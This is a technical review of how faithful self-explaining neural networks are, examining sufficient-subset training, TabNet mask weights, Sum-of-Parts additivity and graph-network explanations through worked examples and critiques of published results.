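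### Training for sufficient subsets

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a network to select a small subset of features that is enough to keep its prediction the same. They prove that finding the smallest such subset is NP-complete even when every withheld feature takes a fixed value, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large networks. Their network learns to output a good subset directly instead of searching for the smallest one.

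The network first reads the complete input and outputs a class for the input and a score for each feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network also reads a second version of the input, which keeps the subset but changes the other features. The training loss penalises wrong classes, a different class on the second reading, and high feature scores, which lead to large subsets.

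What "enough" means depends on how the other features change. They can take a fixed value such as zero (baseline sufficiency), random values (probabilistic sufficiency) or the most damaging values within a small distance of the original ones (robust sufficiency). Each network below trained for the kind of sufficiency in its row:

| | Subset size (% of input) | Same prediction (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
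|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, baseline | 23.69 | 96.52 | −1.26 |
| MNIST, probabilistic | 0.65 | 99.11 | +0.36 |
| MNIST, robust | 1.42 | 99.28 | +0.15 |
| ImageNet, robust | 0.46 | 80.88 | −4.7 |
| Film reviews, baseline | 28.96 | 98.05 | −0.89 |

The robust results look better than they are because, on these images, the most damaging change could alter a pixel's value by at most 0.12, which left most of the original picture visible. If a network resists such small changes, even an empty subset is sufficient in this sense.

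The probabilistic result on MNIST is more surprising, because about five pixels were enough to determine the predicted digit when all the others were random. This could have the same cause as L2X's single-pixel selections. One network chooses the subset after processing the whole image and also learns to respond to that subset, so the positions of a few black pixels among random ones could encode the digit. Bassan and colleagues measured sufficiency with the same network, which would respond to such a code. Ruling out this possibility would require a separate predictor like EVAL-X.

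Even when a subset is sufficient, other features may have influenced the original prediction, because the network made it from the complete input. Training also doesn't guarantee sufficiency for every input. On ImageNet, the subset was not sufficient for almost one image in five. A user can check baseline sufficiency for any single explanation by running the network once more with the other features set to the fixed value. Robust sufficiency is much harder to check, because the prediction has to stay the same under every allowed combination of changes.

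## What a zero and a weight mean in a TabNet mask

TabNet has none of these protections, but people often read its masks as if it did. Arık and Pfister write that if a feature's mask entry is zero, the feature "should have no contribution to the decision". *Group-informed attentive framework for enhanced diabetes mellitus progression prediction* (2024) repeats the sentence almost word for word. *Interpretable deep learning for the prediction of ICU admission likelihood and mortality* (2022), a study of COVID-19 patients, goes further by treating the size of each entry as a measure of how significant the feature is for that patient. It also concludes from the many near-zero entries that TabNet had selected the right features, but the masks would be just as sparse if TabNet had selected the wrong ones.

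### What a zero rules out

At each step, TabNet multiplies every rescaled feature by its mask entry, so a feature with an entry of zero reaches that step's feature transformer as a zero, whatever its real value. This part of the claim is exact, which is a stronger guarantee than LIME or SHAP can provide. Anyone who has the row and the masks can work out what each step's transformer received.

The claim needs sparsemax, though, so it does not apply to the softmax masks in PyTorch Frame's version.

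A feature with a zero at one step can still have a positive weight at another. Its weight might be zero in the first mask and 0.8 in the second, so only a feature with a zero at every step stays out of all the feature transformers that contribute to the prediction. Such features may be uncommon, since even the two-step TabNet that Si and colleagues trained left no feature out.

A feature that has a zero at every step can still affect the output by changing the masks. TabNet computes new masks for every row, and the first mask comes from a[0], a vector that summarises the complete row before any masking. If the masks stay the same, changing the feature's value cannot change the output.

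### A feature with only zeros that changes the output

Here is a small TabNet with three rescaled features, two steps and γ = 1.5. Its layers are simplified, but a trained model could behave the same way.

- The scores for the first mask are (2·x3, −2·x3, −5).
- The first step adds up the masked features and doubles the result.
- The scores for the second mask, before the prior scale, are always (2, 2, −2).
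- The second step adds up the masked features without doubling.
- The model's output is the sum of the two steps.

Take a row with x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, and compare two values of x3:

| | x3 = 1 | x3 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| First mask | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| First step's result | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Prior scale | (0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) |
| Second mask | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Second step's result | 1 | 3 |
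| Output | 7 | 5 |
| Aggregate importance | (0.86, 0.14, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |

The third feature has a zero in every mask and in both aggregates, but reversing its sign lowers the output from 7 to 5 because this feature determines which of the other two counts double.

A hospital's TabNet could use the troponin level in this way to choose whether to rely on the heart images or the chest X-ray, and the explanation would still show no importance for troponin. For the same reason, a bank can't use zeros in a mask to show that its model ignores a customer's sex. The bank would have to remove the sex column, and even then other columns could serve as proxies.

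This kind of influence is easy to miss. In the example, the masks are the same for every x3 of 0.25 or more, because the top-scoring feature then leads by at least 1 and sparsemax gives it all the weight. Changing x3 from 1 to 0.9 would not change the output, and the gradient with respect to x3 would be zero.

### Why SUWR does not have this problem

SUWR bases each choice only on values it has already revealed. To use x3 in choosing between the other two features, it would first have to reveal x3, which would then appear in the selection.

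A similar restriction, making a[0] a learned constant instead of a summary of the row, would give TabNet the same protection. The first mask would then be the same for every row, the second could depend only on the features that the first one kept, and so on. By the argument that proves SUWR has no leakage, a feature with a zero at every step could no longer affect the output.

On Syn4, this version could put X11 in the first mask for every row and lose little accuracy. On a table where no single column is a natural starting point, the first step would probably be less useful. It is unclear how much the change would reduce accuracy, and nobody seems to have published results for it.

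### Why 0.6 need not mean more than 0.3

Arık and Pfister justify reading the weights as importances by considering a linear feature transformer. Their argument is not quite right even in that case, because the transformer has weights of its own. If these are w, the step computes

w_1·M_1·x_1 + w_2·M_2·x_2 + w_3·M_3·x_3

and the coefficient of feature j is w_j·M_j, not M_j.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
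|---|---|---|---|
| Mask entry | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Transformer's weight | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Feature 1's mask entry is half of feature 2's, but its effect per unit is five times as large. Mask entries would fairly measure relative effect only if the transformer weighted every feature equally, and the training loss does not encourage this.

Comparing one feature's mask entries across rows is safer than comparing different features' entries in one row. In the linear case, a feature with an entry of 0.3 for one patient and 0.6 for another has twice the coefficient for the second patient, because w_j is the same for both. TabNet's transformers are nonlinear, so even this comparison can be misleading.

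The entry also leaves out the feature's value. Suppose the average age in a table is 40 and the mask gives age an entry of 0.9 for a 40-year-old. Unless the model has learned to shift the scale, the rescaled age is zero, and the transformer receives 0.9 × 0 = 0, the same as if the entry had been zero. The only effect of the 0.9 is to leave less weight for the other features, but the mask makes age look dominant in that step.

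The opening post of *Research : Binary Mask vs Sparse Mask?* raises the question of whether one mask should express both selection and importance. It proposes using binary masks to select features and measuring importance from the outputs of the feature transformers. A nonzero entry would then mean that the transformer received the feature's full value. But the measure of importance would depend entirely on the steps' outputs, and TabNet's existing way of using them also has problems.

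### A large step weight with no effect

The step weight η is the sum of the positive entries in a step's output. It is computed without the final linear layer, W, so a step can have a large η and no effect on the prediction.

Suppose each step outputs two numbers and the final layer subtracts the second from the first, so W = (1, −1). The first step uses only feature 1 and always outputs two equal numbers. The second step uses only feature 2.

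| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Step's output after ReLU | (5, 5) | (1, 0) |
| η | 10 | 1 |
| Effect on the model's output | 5 − 5 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

As long as the second mask stays the same, the output depends only on feature 2. Yet the aggregate importance is (0.91, 0.09), which makes feature 1 appear to account for nearly everything.

In a model with several classes, W has a separate set of weights for each class, but each step has only one η, so the aggregate is the same for every class. A doctor can't use it to see why the model predicted one diagnosis rather than another.

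An easy improvement would be to report how much each step adds to the output next to its mask. Because the final layer is linear, step i adds exactly W · ReLU(d[i]) to the output for each class. In the example these amounts are 0 and 1. They add up to the output, apart from a constant, and show whether a step raised or lowered it. They do not divide a step's effect among the features in its mask, so it is better not to multiply them by the masks.

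### A step can matter and still get no importance

A step that outputs only negative numbers has an η of zero, so its mask does not count in the aggregate. This can hide features that mattered.

In the hospital model, suppose one step raises the predicted risk when troponin is high and outputs only negative numbers when troponin is normal. For a patient with normal troponin, η is zero and the step gives troponin no importance. But the normal result is the reason this step did not raise the risk, and a doctor who asked why the model considered the patient safe would want to know that.

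A step's features can also act through a[i], the part of the step's output that helps compute the next mask, but this part doesn't count towards η. On Syn4, a step could use X11 only to help later steps select the right features. The aggregate would then give X11 zero importance, even though X11 had all the weight in that step's mask. The separate masks can therefore show switch features that the aggregate misses. If every step outputs only negative numbers, the aggregate formula divides zero by zero.

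Some researchers leave η out. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Epithelial Cytokine Responses* (2026), a study of lab-grown airway tissue, defines a feature's importance as the sum of its mask entries over all steps and samples. With this definition, a switch feature cannot disappear, but a step with no effect counts as much as one that determines the prediction.

The two definitions can rank features differently. In the worked example from the TabNet section, the weighted aggregate puts feature 1 ahead of feature 2, at 0.51 against 0.41, but the plain sum gives both 0.87 (0.65 + 0.22 and 0.35 + 0.52). Papers that report "TabNet importance" therefore do not always report the same quantity, and readers need each paper's formula to compare the results.

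### How well the masks match known features

Constructed examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The most useful figures come from Oosterhuis and colleagues, who ran TabNet on the synthetic datasets with the settings that Arık and Pfister recommend.

On Syn2, TabNet found 98.7% of the relevant features, and 5.6% of its selected features were irrelevant. On Syn1, where the label depends on the product of two features, 57.9% of its selected features were irrelevant. For comparison, a selection of both relevant features and three irrelevant ones would be 60% irrelevant, and a selection of all 11 features would be 82% irrelevant.

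These rates depend on how large a mask entry has to be before the feature counts as selected. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* does not state this threshold. If any positive entry at any step counted, some of the irrelevant features counted as selected may have had tiny weights, in which case the rates make the masks look worse than they are.

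The best evidence in TabNet's favour is how often it selected the switch feature, X11. It did so for nearly every input on Syn4, in line with Arık and Pfister's pictures, and for 98.9% of inputs on Syn5, far more often than INVASE did.

The difference probably comes from the penalty. INVASE's penalty grows with every feature it selects, whereas TabNet's grows with the entropy of each mask. A mask that puts all its weight on X11, the switch, has zero entropy. If TabNet has a spare step, it can select X11 there without increasing the penalty, so training gives it little incentive to leave X11 out of the masks.

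The order of the masks may be misleading. Oosterhuis and colleagues observed that TabNet usually selects X11 only at a later step, whereas SUWR consistently learns to select it first. If an earlier TabNet step has already chosen between the two groups of features, the sign of X11 must have reached it through a[0] or through features that a[0] helped to choose. Someone reading the masks in order would then wrongly conclude that the model chose the right group before using X11. Oosterhuis and colleagues don't report whether the earlier masks depended on X11.

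A simpler switching task in the guide to the R version suggests they can. The guide's TabNet, trained on 5,000 rows, gives weight to the switch in every row and moves the remaining weight between two pairs of features as the switch changes. The first mask already shows this pattern, which requires information about the switch from before the first selection. The explanation is still fair in this case, since the same mask also gives weight to the switch.

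### Leakage and deletion tests

TabNet has failed one direct test for leakage, the experiment of Oosterhuis and colleagues with ten binary features.

When features are equally often 0 and 1, TabNet has an extra way to leak information through its mask, which L2X and INVASE lack once their selections are all-or-nothing. Batch normalisation turns each of these features into −1 or 1, apart from a learned scale and shift. Multiplying by the mask then gives a number whose size is the mask entry. The next layer can therefore recover the entry, which can be any number from zero to one, as well as the feature.

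The label in this test has six possible values (0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25). TabNet could select the same two features for every row and still encode the label by dividing the weight between them in six different ways:

| Label | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Weight on the second feature | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

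A list of the selected features would not show this code, because the list would never change. We can't tell from the experiment whether TabNet used the weights, the choice of features or both. The code is harder to use with features that take many different values, because one can then no longer work out the weight from the size of the masked number.

No comparable test seems to exist for TabNet on real data. Jethani and colleagues did not include TabNet in the experiments that introduced EVAL-X. TabNet can leak, but how much it leaks on an ordinary medical or financial table is unknown.

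Deletion tests of TabNet's masks also seem to be missing from the literature, which is surprising because they would be easy to run. A researcher could replace the values of the features that have a zero at every step with those from another row, then run the model again.

The model has to compute new masks for the changed row. If the researcher keeps the old ones, the output cannot change, so TabNet passes the test automatically. In the three-feature example, reversing x3 leaves the output at 7 with the old masks and lowers it to 5 with new ones. The difference measures how much x3 affects the output through feature selection alone.

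### Agreement with SHAP

SHAP is a partial check because it changes features and reruns the whole model, including the part that computes the masks. In the three-feature example with x3 = 1, if absent features are set to zero, the Shapley values are 5.25, 1.25 and 0.5. The third feature gets a small share of the output of 7, although its weight in the masks is zero.

The SHAP ranking that Arık and Pfister used for the Adult data described a different model. *Development and external validation of an interpretable deep learning model* (2026) makes a more useful comparison by applying both methods to the same TabNet, which predicts immune-related side effects in patients with liver cancer.

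| | Rank by average mask weight | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| CD4/CD8 ratio (two types of immune cell) | 1 | 1 |
| IgG (an antibody) | 2 | 2 |
| Albumin | 3 | 3 |
| Platelets | 4 | 5 |
| CD19-positive B cells | 5 | 6 |
| Age | 7 | 4 |
| Tumour stage | 8 | 7 |

The top three are the same, and the rank correlation over these seven features is 0.89. This good agreement suggests that the average weights were a reasonable guide to which features mattered overall in this model.

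Age is the main exception. It may affect the prediction partly by changing which other features the model uses, as x3 does in the example. It may also have a large effect per unit of mask weight, like the feature with an entry of 0.3. The two rankings are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but running the model with old and new masks could be.

The averages can also agree despite large errors for single patients, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The masks are promoted mainly as explanations of individual predictions, so it would be more relevant to compare each patient's mask with that patient's SHAP values.

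## What the guarantee of Sum-of-Parts covers

Unlike TabNet's mask weights, the scores in Sum-of-Parts have an exact relation to the model's output. The guarantee is that the output equals the sum of each group's weight times the frozen backbone's logit for that group. This holds exactly for every input because the model computes its output this way. The Sum-of-Parts paper calls the weighted sum a "faithful-by-construction" explanation of the model's decision. This is the additivity described in the first section, and it does not imply sufficiency or the absence of other influences.

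The earlier example had three groups with weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0 and logits of 8, 4 and 9, so the output was 6.6. Suppose sparsemax computed these weights from scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. How much group 1 matters then depends on how one removes it:

| What happens to group 1 | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Delete its term and keep the other terms fixed | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Take it off the list and recompute the weights | 4.5 | 2.1 |
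| Black out its patches and run the whole model again | 6.2 (invented) | 0.4 |

The guarantee covers only the first row. In the second, the weights of the other two groups become 0.9 and 0.1, so group 3 now contributes to the output. The third row shows whether the model would still predict a beagle without those patches. Here the generator receives a changed image and can form new groups. If the photograph shows two beagles, the new groups could cover the second dog, and the output would hardly change. The sum doesn't limit the number in this row, which could be almost anything.

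A weight of zero guarantees more in Sum-of-Parts than in TabNet. Removing group 3 from the original list changes nothing, because the sparsemax threshold depends only on the groups that score above it. The patches in group 3 can still matter, since they may also belong to other groups and the generator takes them as input.

### What the sum leaves unexplained

Most of the computation happens before the sum. The generator compares all the patches to form groups, but the explanation does not show why it formed those groups. The weights come from comparing long vectors, so two groups with the same logit can get very different weights. Inside a group, the backbone turns about 39 patches into one number. That number could depend on a single patch, an outline or an interaction between distant patches, and Sum-of-Parts does not divide it any further.

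*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) describes a similar limit in models that compare an input with learned prototypes. These models' explanations are exact in terms of the prototypes, but are no longer guaranteed to be exact when someone translates the prototypes back into parts of the input.

The separate weights for each class can also produce a surprising result:

| | Beagle | Castle |
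|---|---|---|
| Logit for group 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Logit for group 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weights of the two groups | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Output | 6 | 4 |

The backbone gives "castle" a higher logit than "beagle" for both groups, yet the model predicts "beagle". Each class's score is still the exact sum of its group contributions. The explanation for "beagle" shows that group 1 contributed everything, but not that the backbone scored "castle" higher on the same patches. Training could encourage this, because the loss falls when a wrong class puts its weight on a group with a low logit for that class. You et al. don't report how often the model predicts a class that doesn't have the highest logit in any group. Showing each group's logits for the main competing class would reveal such cases.

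You and colleagues rely on the guarantee when they use Sum-of-Parts to study maps of matter in the universe. When predicting the average matter density, the model gave an average of 50.7% of the weight to voids (regions emptier than average) and 34.0% to dense clusters. They write that the guarantee gives confidence that such findings are not misleading. The guarantee establishes that the model averaged the backbone's estimates in these proportions, but not that the voids themselves determined those estimates, since the backbone could also be responding to the blanked-out area around them.

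Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who introduced this kind of weighted sum, tested faithfulness instead of assuming it from the form of the model. They removed features, recorded how much the predicted probability fell, and checked whether the falls matched the relevance scores.

### Fidelity

Fidelity measures whether the stated contributions add up to the model's output. You et al. convert both the output and the sum of the contributions into class probabilities, then average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two over inputs, so a perfect score is zero.

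Sum-of-Parts scores zero because the two quantities are the same number. An untrained version with random weights would also score zero, so the score is not evidence that training found good groups.

On ImageNet, SHAP scored 0.015, LIME 3.866 and FullGrad 13.567. SHAP's score is close to zero because Shapley values add up to the output by definition, apart from a baseline and estimation error. FullGrad's gradient terms also add up exactly to the output, but they no longer do once it takes their absolute values and rescales them to make a heat map. The Sum-of-Parts paper concludes that the methods with nonzero scores are not faithful. This conclusion is too strong, because a method can rank features correctly even if its values are on the wrong scale.

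The fidelity results for the other two datasets look unreliable. Each of six methods has the same score on the maps as on the text task MultiRC, to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

### Insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion tests evaluate a ranking of features. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds features from most to least important. If the ranking is good, the probability of the predicted class should rise quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. A deletion test removes the most important features first, so a smaller area is better.

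Neither test was designed for groups, so You and colleagues grow or shrink all the groups at once, in steps of 10% of the features, and use the generator's attention to decide which features come first. They divide each probability by the model's probability with all the features. The tests thus examine an order of patches that the explanation doesn't show, and they leave out the group weights, which are part of the explanation.

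| | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | MultiRC insertion | MultiRC deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.930 | 0.109 | 1.018 | 0.949 |
| SHAP-F | 0.878 | 0.421 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| LIME-F | 0.859 | 0.476 | 0.869 | 0.778 |
| FRESH, without retraining | 0.759 | 0.417 | 0.937 | 0.710 |

Sum-of-Parts has the best insertion score on both tasks. The score above 1 on MultiRC means the model was more confident, on average, with part of the text than with all of it. The lead of Sum-of-Parts on ImageNet depends on the ablation value, which is the colour used to fill the missing pixels. When You and colleagues used a random colour from the image instead of black, Sum-of-Parts scored 0.910 and SHAP-F 0.909.

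On the deletion test, Sum-of-Parts is the best of 15 methods on ImageNet and the worst of 12 on MultiRC. You et al. argue that the test favours models that depend on few features. If a picture shows several flowers, removing one destroys the prediction of a model that uses only that flower but has little effect on a model that averages over all of them, even though the second model's explanation may be just as faithful. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain why Sum-of-Parts, which also averages over groups, does so well on ImageNet.

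The ImageNet deletion score may be an artefact. It drops from 0.109 to 0.014 when each step removes a single patch, about 0.5% of the image, instead of 10%. If each step counts at its starting value, a model that lost all its confidence at the first step would score 0.100 with the large steps and 0.005 with the small ones. Both reported scores are only 0.009 higher, which is consistent with a model that loses nearly all its confidence when one patch is removed. This is hard to believe for Sum-of-Parts, because its accuracy falls slowly as its groups shrink.

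On the maps, the tests use squared error, so a higher deletion score is better. Archipelago, a method that looks for interacting pairs of features, scored 0.036, LIME 0.028 and Sum-of-Parts 0.027. However, each of the ten competing methods has the same insertion score as deletion score, so this ranking deserves little weight.

Even without these oddities, the tests would not measure only the quality of an explanation. Each method in the comparison has its own predictive model, and a model that predicts well when patches are missing gets a better insertion score even if its explanation is no more faithful.

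### Predicting the class from the masks

The generator reads the whole image, so its masks could encode the image's class, as in the models with leakage. Weiqiu You and colleagues tested this by training separate networks (probes) to predict the ImageNet class from the masks alone. With 1,000 classes, random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

| Accuracy from the masks alone (%) | Convolutional probe | Linear probe | Vision transformer probe |
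|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.10 | 2.62 | 0.07 |
| FullGrad-F | 13.40 | 2.95 | 0.16 |
| FRESH, without retraining | 2.55 | 3.61 | 0.08 |
| SHAP-F | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The main text reports only the convolutional probe, a standard type of image network. Its result makes a crude code unlikely, such as a recognisable mask shape for each class. But the linear probe, the simplest of the three, reached 26 times the chance rate on the same masks, and did almost as well on them as on FullGrad's. The Sum-of-Parts masks therefore seem to contain some information about the class.

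A probe may also score at chance because it is a bad probe. On the FullGrad masks, the vision transformer reached 0.16% accuracy and the convolutional probe 13.40%. If the transformer had been the only probe, these masks would also have seemed to reveal nothing about the label.

A high score doesn't prove leakage either, as with the highlighted film reviews discussed earlier. A giraffe-shaped mask reveals the class, but so do the patches inside it, and none of the probes received those patches.

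The test also detects only information that helps to predict the class. For example, if the generator moved a group one patch to the left whenever there was water in the background, the mask would carry information about withheld patches. The probe would detect this only if water helped to predict the class.

### What freezing the backbone prevents

The frozen backbone probably protects against codes better than the probe results suggest. In L2X and INVASE, the predictor learns what the selector's patterns mean. The Sum-of-Parts backbone finished training before the generator existed, so it cannot learn that a group in the top left corner stands for "beagle".

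The group selector trains together with the generator, so they could develop a code, but they could use it only to weight the backbone's results. Because the weights are never negative and sum to one, the output for a class lies between the lowest and highest logits that the backbone gave it. If the logits for "beagle" are 3 and 6, no code can raise the output above 6.

The generator can also adapt to the backbone. It could recognise a beagle from the whole image and then pick patches that make the backbone output a high logit for "beagle", even if they show little of the dog. REAL-X does not rule this out either. One could check for it by giving the same masked images to a second network that was not involved in the training. If the groups contain real evidence, the second network should usually predict the same class. The Sum-of-Parts paper reports no such test.

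### Images with most patches missing

Freezing the backbone has a drawback, because it was trained on complete images and must now process images that are four-fifths black. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of an image pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and makes a network worse at using the visible parts. LIME, which relies on such images, then produced explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

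You and colleagues respond that vision transformers suffer much less from this than older convolutional networks, citing the same 2022 work. But that work's remedy was to drop the missing patches from the transformer's input. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also reports correct predictions from transformers on partly masked images when it discards the masked patches. Sum-of-Parts instead multiplies the image by the mask, so the transformer still processes the black squares.

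Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give more recent evidence in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Wong also co-wrote Sum-of-Parts. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to detect brain tumours. For one scan, the model correctly predicted "tumour" from the complete image, but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Most errors were in this direction, even when the researchers did not black out the centre of the image, where tumours are most likely.

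They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and complete images, again with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model predicts "healthy" for 50% of complete images and 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.37. The measure misses errors that cancel out. If masking changed ten predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten from "healthy" to "tumour", the bias would be zero.

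The additive guarantee holds despite this problem. If the backbone gives a group a logit of 8, then 8 enters the sum. But part of that 8 may come from the black area, and the explanation attributes all of it to the visible patches.

Sum-of-Parts could correct for some of this at little cost. Write c_i and y_i for the weight and logit of group i, and y_0 for the backbone's logit on a completely black image. Because the weights sum to one,

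f(x) = y_0 + c_1·(y_1 − y_0) + … + c_m·(y_m − y_0)

In the three-group example, suppose y_0 is 3. The output of 6.6 is then made up of 3 from the black image, 3.25 from group 1 and 0.35 from group 2. Group 2's share of the groups' total falls from 21% to 10%. The black image is only a rough reference, since a half-visible object next to black squares can have other effects, but reporting y_0 would show how much of the output the model produces without any evidence from the image.

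Sridhar and colleagues propose a different correction, MCal, which leaves the model frozen and learns a linear function of its logits, Wy + b, that makes predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. On one of their three medical image datasets, MCal cut the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Changing the transformer to ignore the missing patches only cut it to 0.150, so the 2022 remedy may not work everywhere.

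MCal would fit Sum-of-Parts well, because correcting each group's logits before adding them would keep the sum exact. The bias depends on how much of the image is missing, and Sum-of-Parts always withholds about 80%, so a single correction might be enough. With 1,000 classes, however, W and b have about a million entries. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting with many classes and suggest a simpler W that only rescales each logit.

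For the maps of matter, You and colleagues use a convolutional network, but they argue that setting parts of a map to zero is less unnatural than blacking out parts of a photograph. Zero is the average density on these maps, which supports their point. Still, a large area at exactly the average density would be unusual, because the universe is full of voids and clusters.

### Failures in graph networks

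Similar guarantees have failed in self-explaining graph networks. These networks classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. One part of the network extracts a small piece of the graph, and a classifier predicts the label from that piece.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, study graphs of red and blue nodes. A graph's label is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, both irrelevant to the label. The extractor can count the colours itself, then output the violet node for positive graphs and the green one for the rest. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published types of graph network can reach the best possible accuracy this way whenever every graph contains such irrelevant nodes.

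This model would pass the fidelity test. It has one group with a weight of one, so its contributions add up exactly to the output, even though the explanation contains no red or blue nodes.

Azzolin and colleagues also found such explanations after ordinary training, using settings that favoured short explanations. A network called SMGNN classified 98.9% of the coloured graphs correctly while highlighting green and violet nodes. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, its accuracy was 86.8%, but it highlighted the background. The failure is not inevitable, since another network, GSAT, highlighted the digits.

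Common faithfulness tests often missed the problem. When Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained SMGNN to give the green and violet explanations, two existing tests rejected none of these explanations. One of these tests removes edges, which makes no difference when only the colours matter. Their own test, EST, keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the rest of the graph, and checks whether the prediction ever changes. It rejected 48% of the explanations with 50 attempts per graph, and about 65% with more attempts.

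EST can reject a good explanation because a partial graph differs from the graphs the network was trained on, and it cannot detect unnecessary parts of an explanation. For a set of film reviews, GSAT gave the entire graph as its explanation, and EST rejected none of these explanations because there was nothing left to add back.

The proof does not apply directly to Sum-of-Parts, because it needs a classifier that can learn what the green and violet nodes stand for, and a frozen backbone can't. But EST would still be a useful test for Sum-of-Parts. One would keep the patches in all the groups with nonzero weights, black out different parts of the rest and run the whole model again, including the generator. This would measure how much the other patches influence the choice of groups, which the additive guarantee does not cover. If the groups together cover the whole image, the test would be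 as uninformative as it was for GSAT.

Tests sometimes disagree because they define a good explanation differently. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks, the smallest piece of a graph that is enough to determine the class has a faithfulness of zero. Suppose a graph is classified as positive if it contains any red node, and a particular graph contains three. One red node is a sufficient explanation, but deleting it doesn't change the class. By that paper's definition, a faithful explanation has to include all the possible causes. The flower example that You and colleagues use against the deletion test raises the same issue.

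Another check is to run a model on its own explanation. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that graph networks often select different edges the second time. A graph network scores each edge partly by its surroundings, which change once the network has down-weighted the neighbouring edges. In their synthetic graphs, scores stayed mostly stable for the edges that determine the label but changed a lot for some irrelevant edges. Under a very strong penalty on explanation size, the scores of the important edges became unstable too, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

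Tai and colleagues use this to clean up explanations. They multiply each edge's score by 1 − η·Δ, where Δ is the change between the two runs and η sets the correction's strength. With η = 1, an edge whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 ends up at 0.36, and one that drops from 0.8 to 0.75 ends up at 0.76, so their order reverses. The correction improved the explanations in their experiments and added only 4% to 6% to the computing time.

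Stability still doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. In the coloured graphs, a network that receives only the green node selects it again, because its input contains no more blue nodes than red ones.

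## Whether selections are repeatable and useful to people

When two features carry the same information, like body weight in kilograms and in pounds, chance events during training may decide which one a model uses.

### A duplicated column

Suppose a hospital merges two databases and gets two identical troponin columns. Suppose also that a model's prediction loss is 0.40 with troponin and 0.69 without it, and that each selected feature adds a penalty of 0.1.

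| Selection | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Second copy | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Selecting either copy alone gives the lowest total. Because training starts from random weights, the selector may happen to pass on the first copy more often. The predictor then learns to rely on that copy, which makes it the better choice from then on.

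TabNet doesn't have to settle on one copy at all. Take a single step with a linear feature transformer that gives both copies the weight w and gives age the weight v. It computes

w·(M_1 + M_2)·troponin + v·M_3·age

Only the sum of the two troponin entries affects the result, so these three masks give the same prediction:

| | Troponin, first copy | Troponin, second copy | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
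| Run 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Run 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Troponin ranks first among the columns in runs 1 and 2, but age ranks first in run 3. The masks of runs 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.93, although the two models treat any given patient the same way. TabNet's entropy penalty is lower for these two masks than for the third, but at Arık and Pfister's setting of 0.0001, the loss differs by only about 0.00004.

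Adding up the entries for the two copies makes the three runs agree. This is harder in real tables because most overlap between columns is partial. For example, credit card bills from consecutive months are similar but not identical, so it is unclear which columns to add together.

### Training the same model again

Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, trained several methods ten times each on the same artificial data with ten features, changing only the random seed. In 45% of the rows, feature 6 is close to −10 and determines the label. In 35%, feature 1 is close to 10 and determines it, and in the remaining 20% the label depends on feature 2. They therefore expected feature 6 to have the highest average importance over all rows, followed by features 1 and 2.

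| | Runs with the right top three | Runs with the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| INVASE | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| L2X | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| XTab | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

XTab, the method the paper proposes, averages the parameters of ten separately trained mask networks. All the TabNet runs had a reported accuracy above 99.6%, but the most accurate one ranked an irrelevant feature third, so accuracy could not be used to pick the run with the best ranking.

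These accuracies are higher than should be possible with the data as described. Feature 2 only shifts the odds of the label, so no model should be right more than about 94% of the time. The labels were probably less random than described.

Some of the errors are more understandable because two of the features are correlated. Features 1 and 6 never take their extreme values in the same row, which gives them a correlation of about 0.64, so a network could rely more on either one and predict equally well. But this doesn't explain why three TabNet runs ranked pure noise third.

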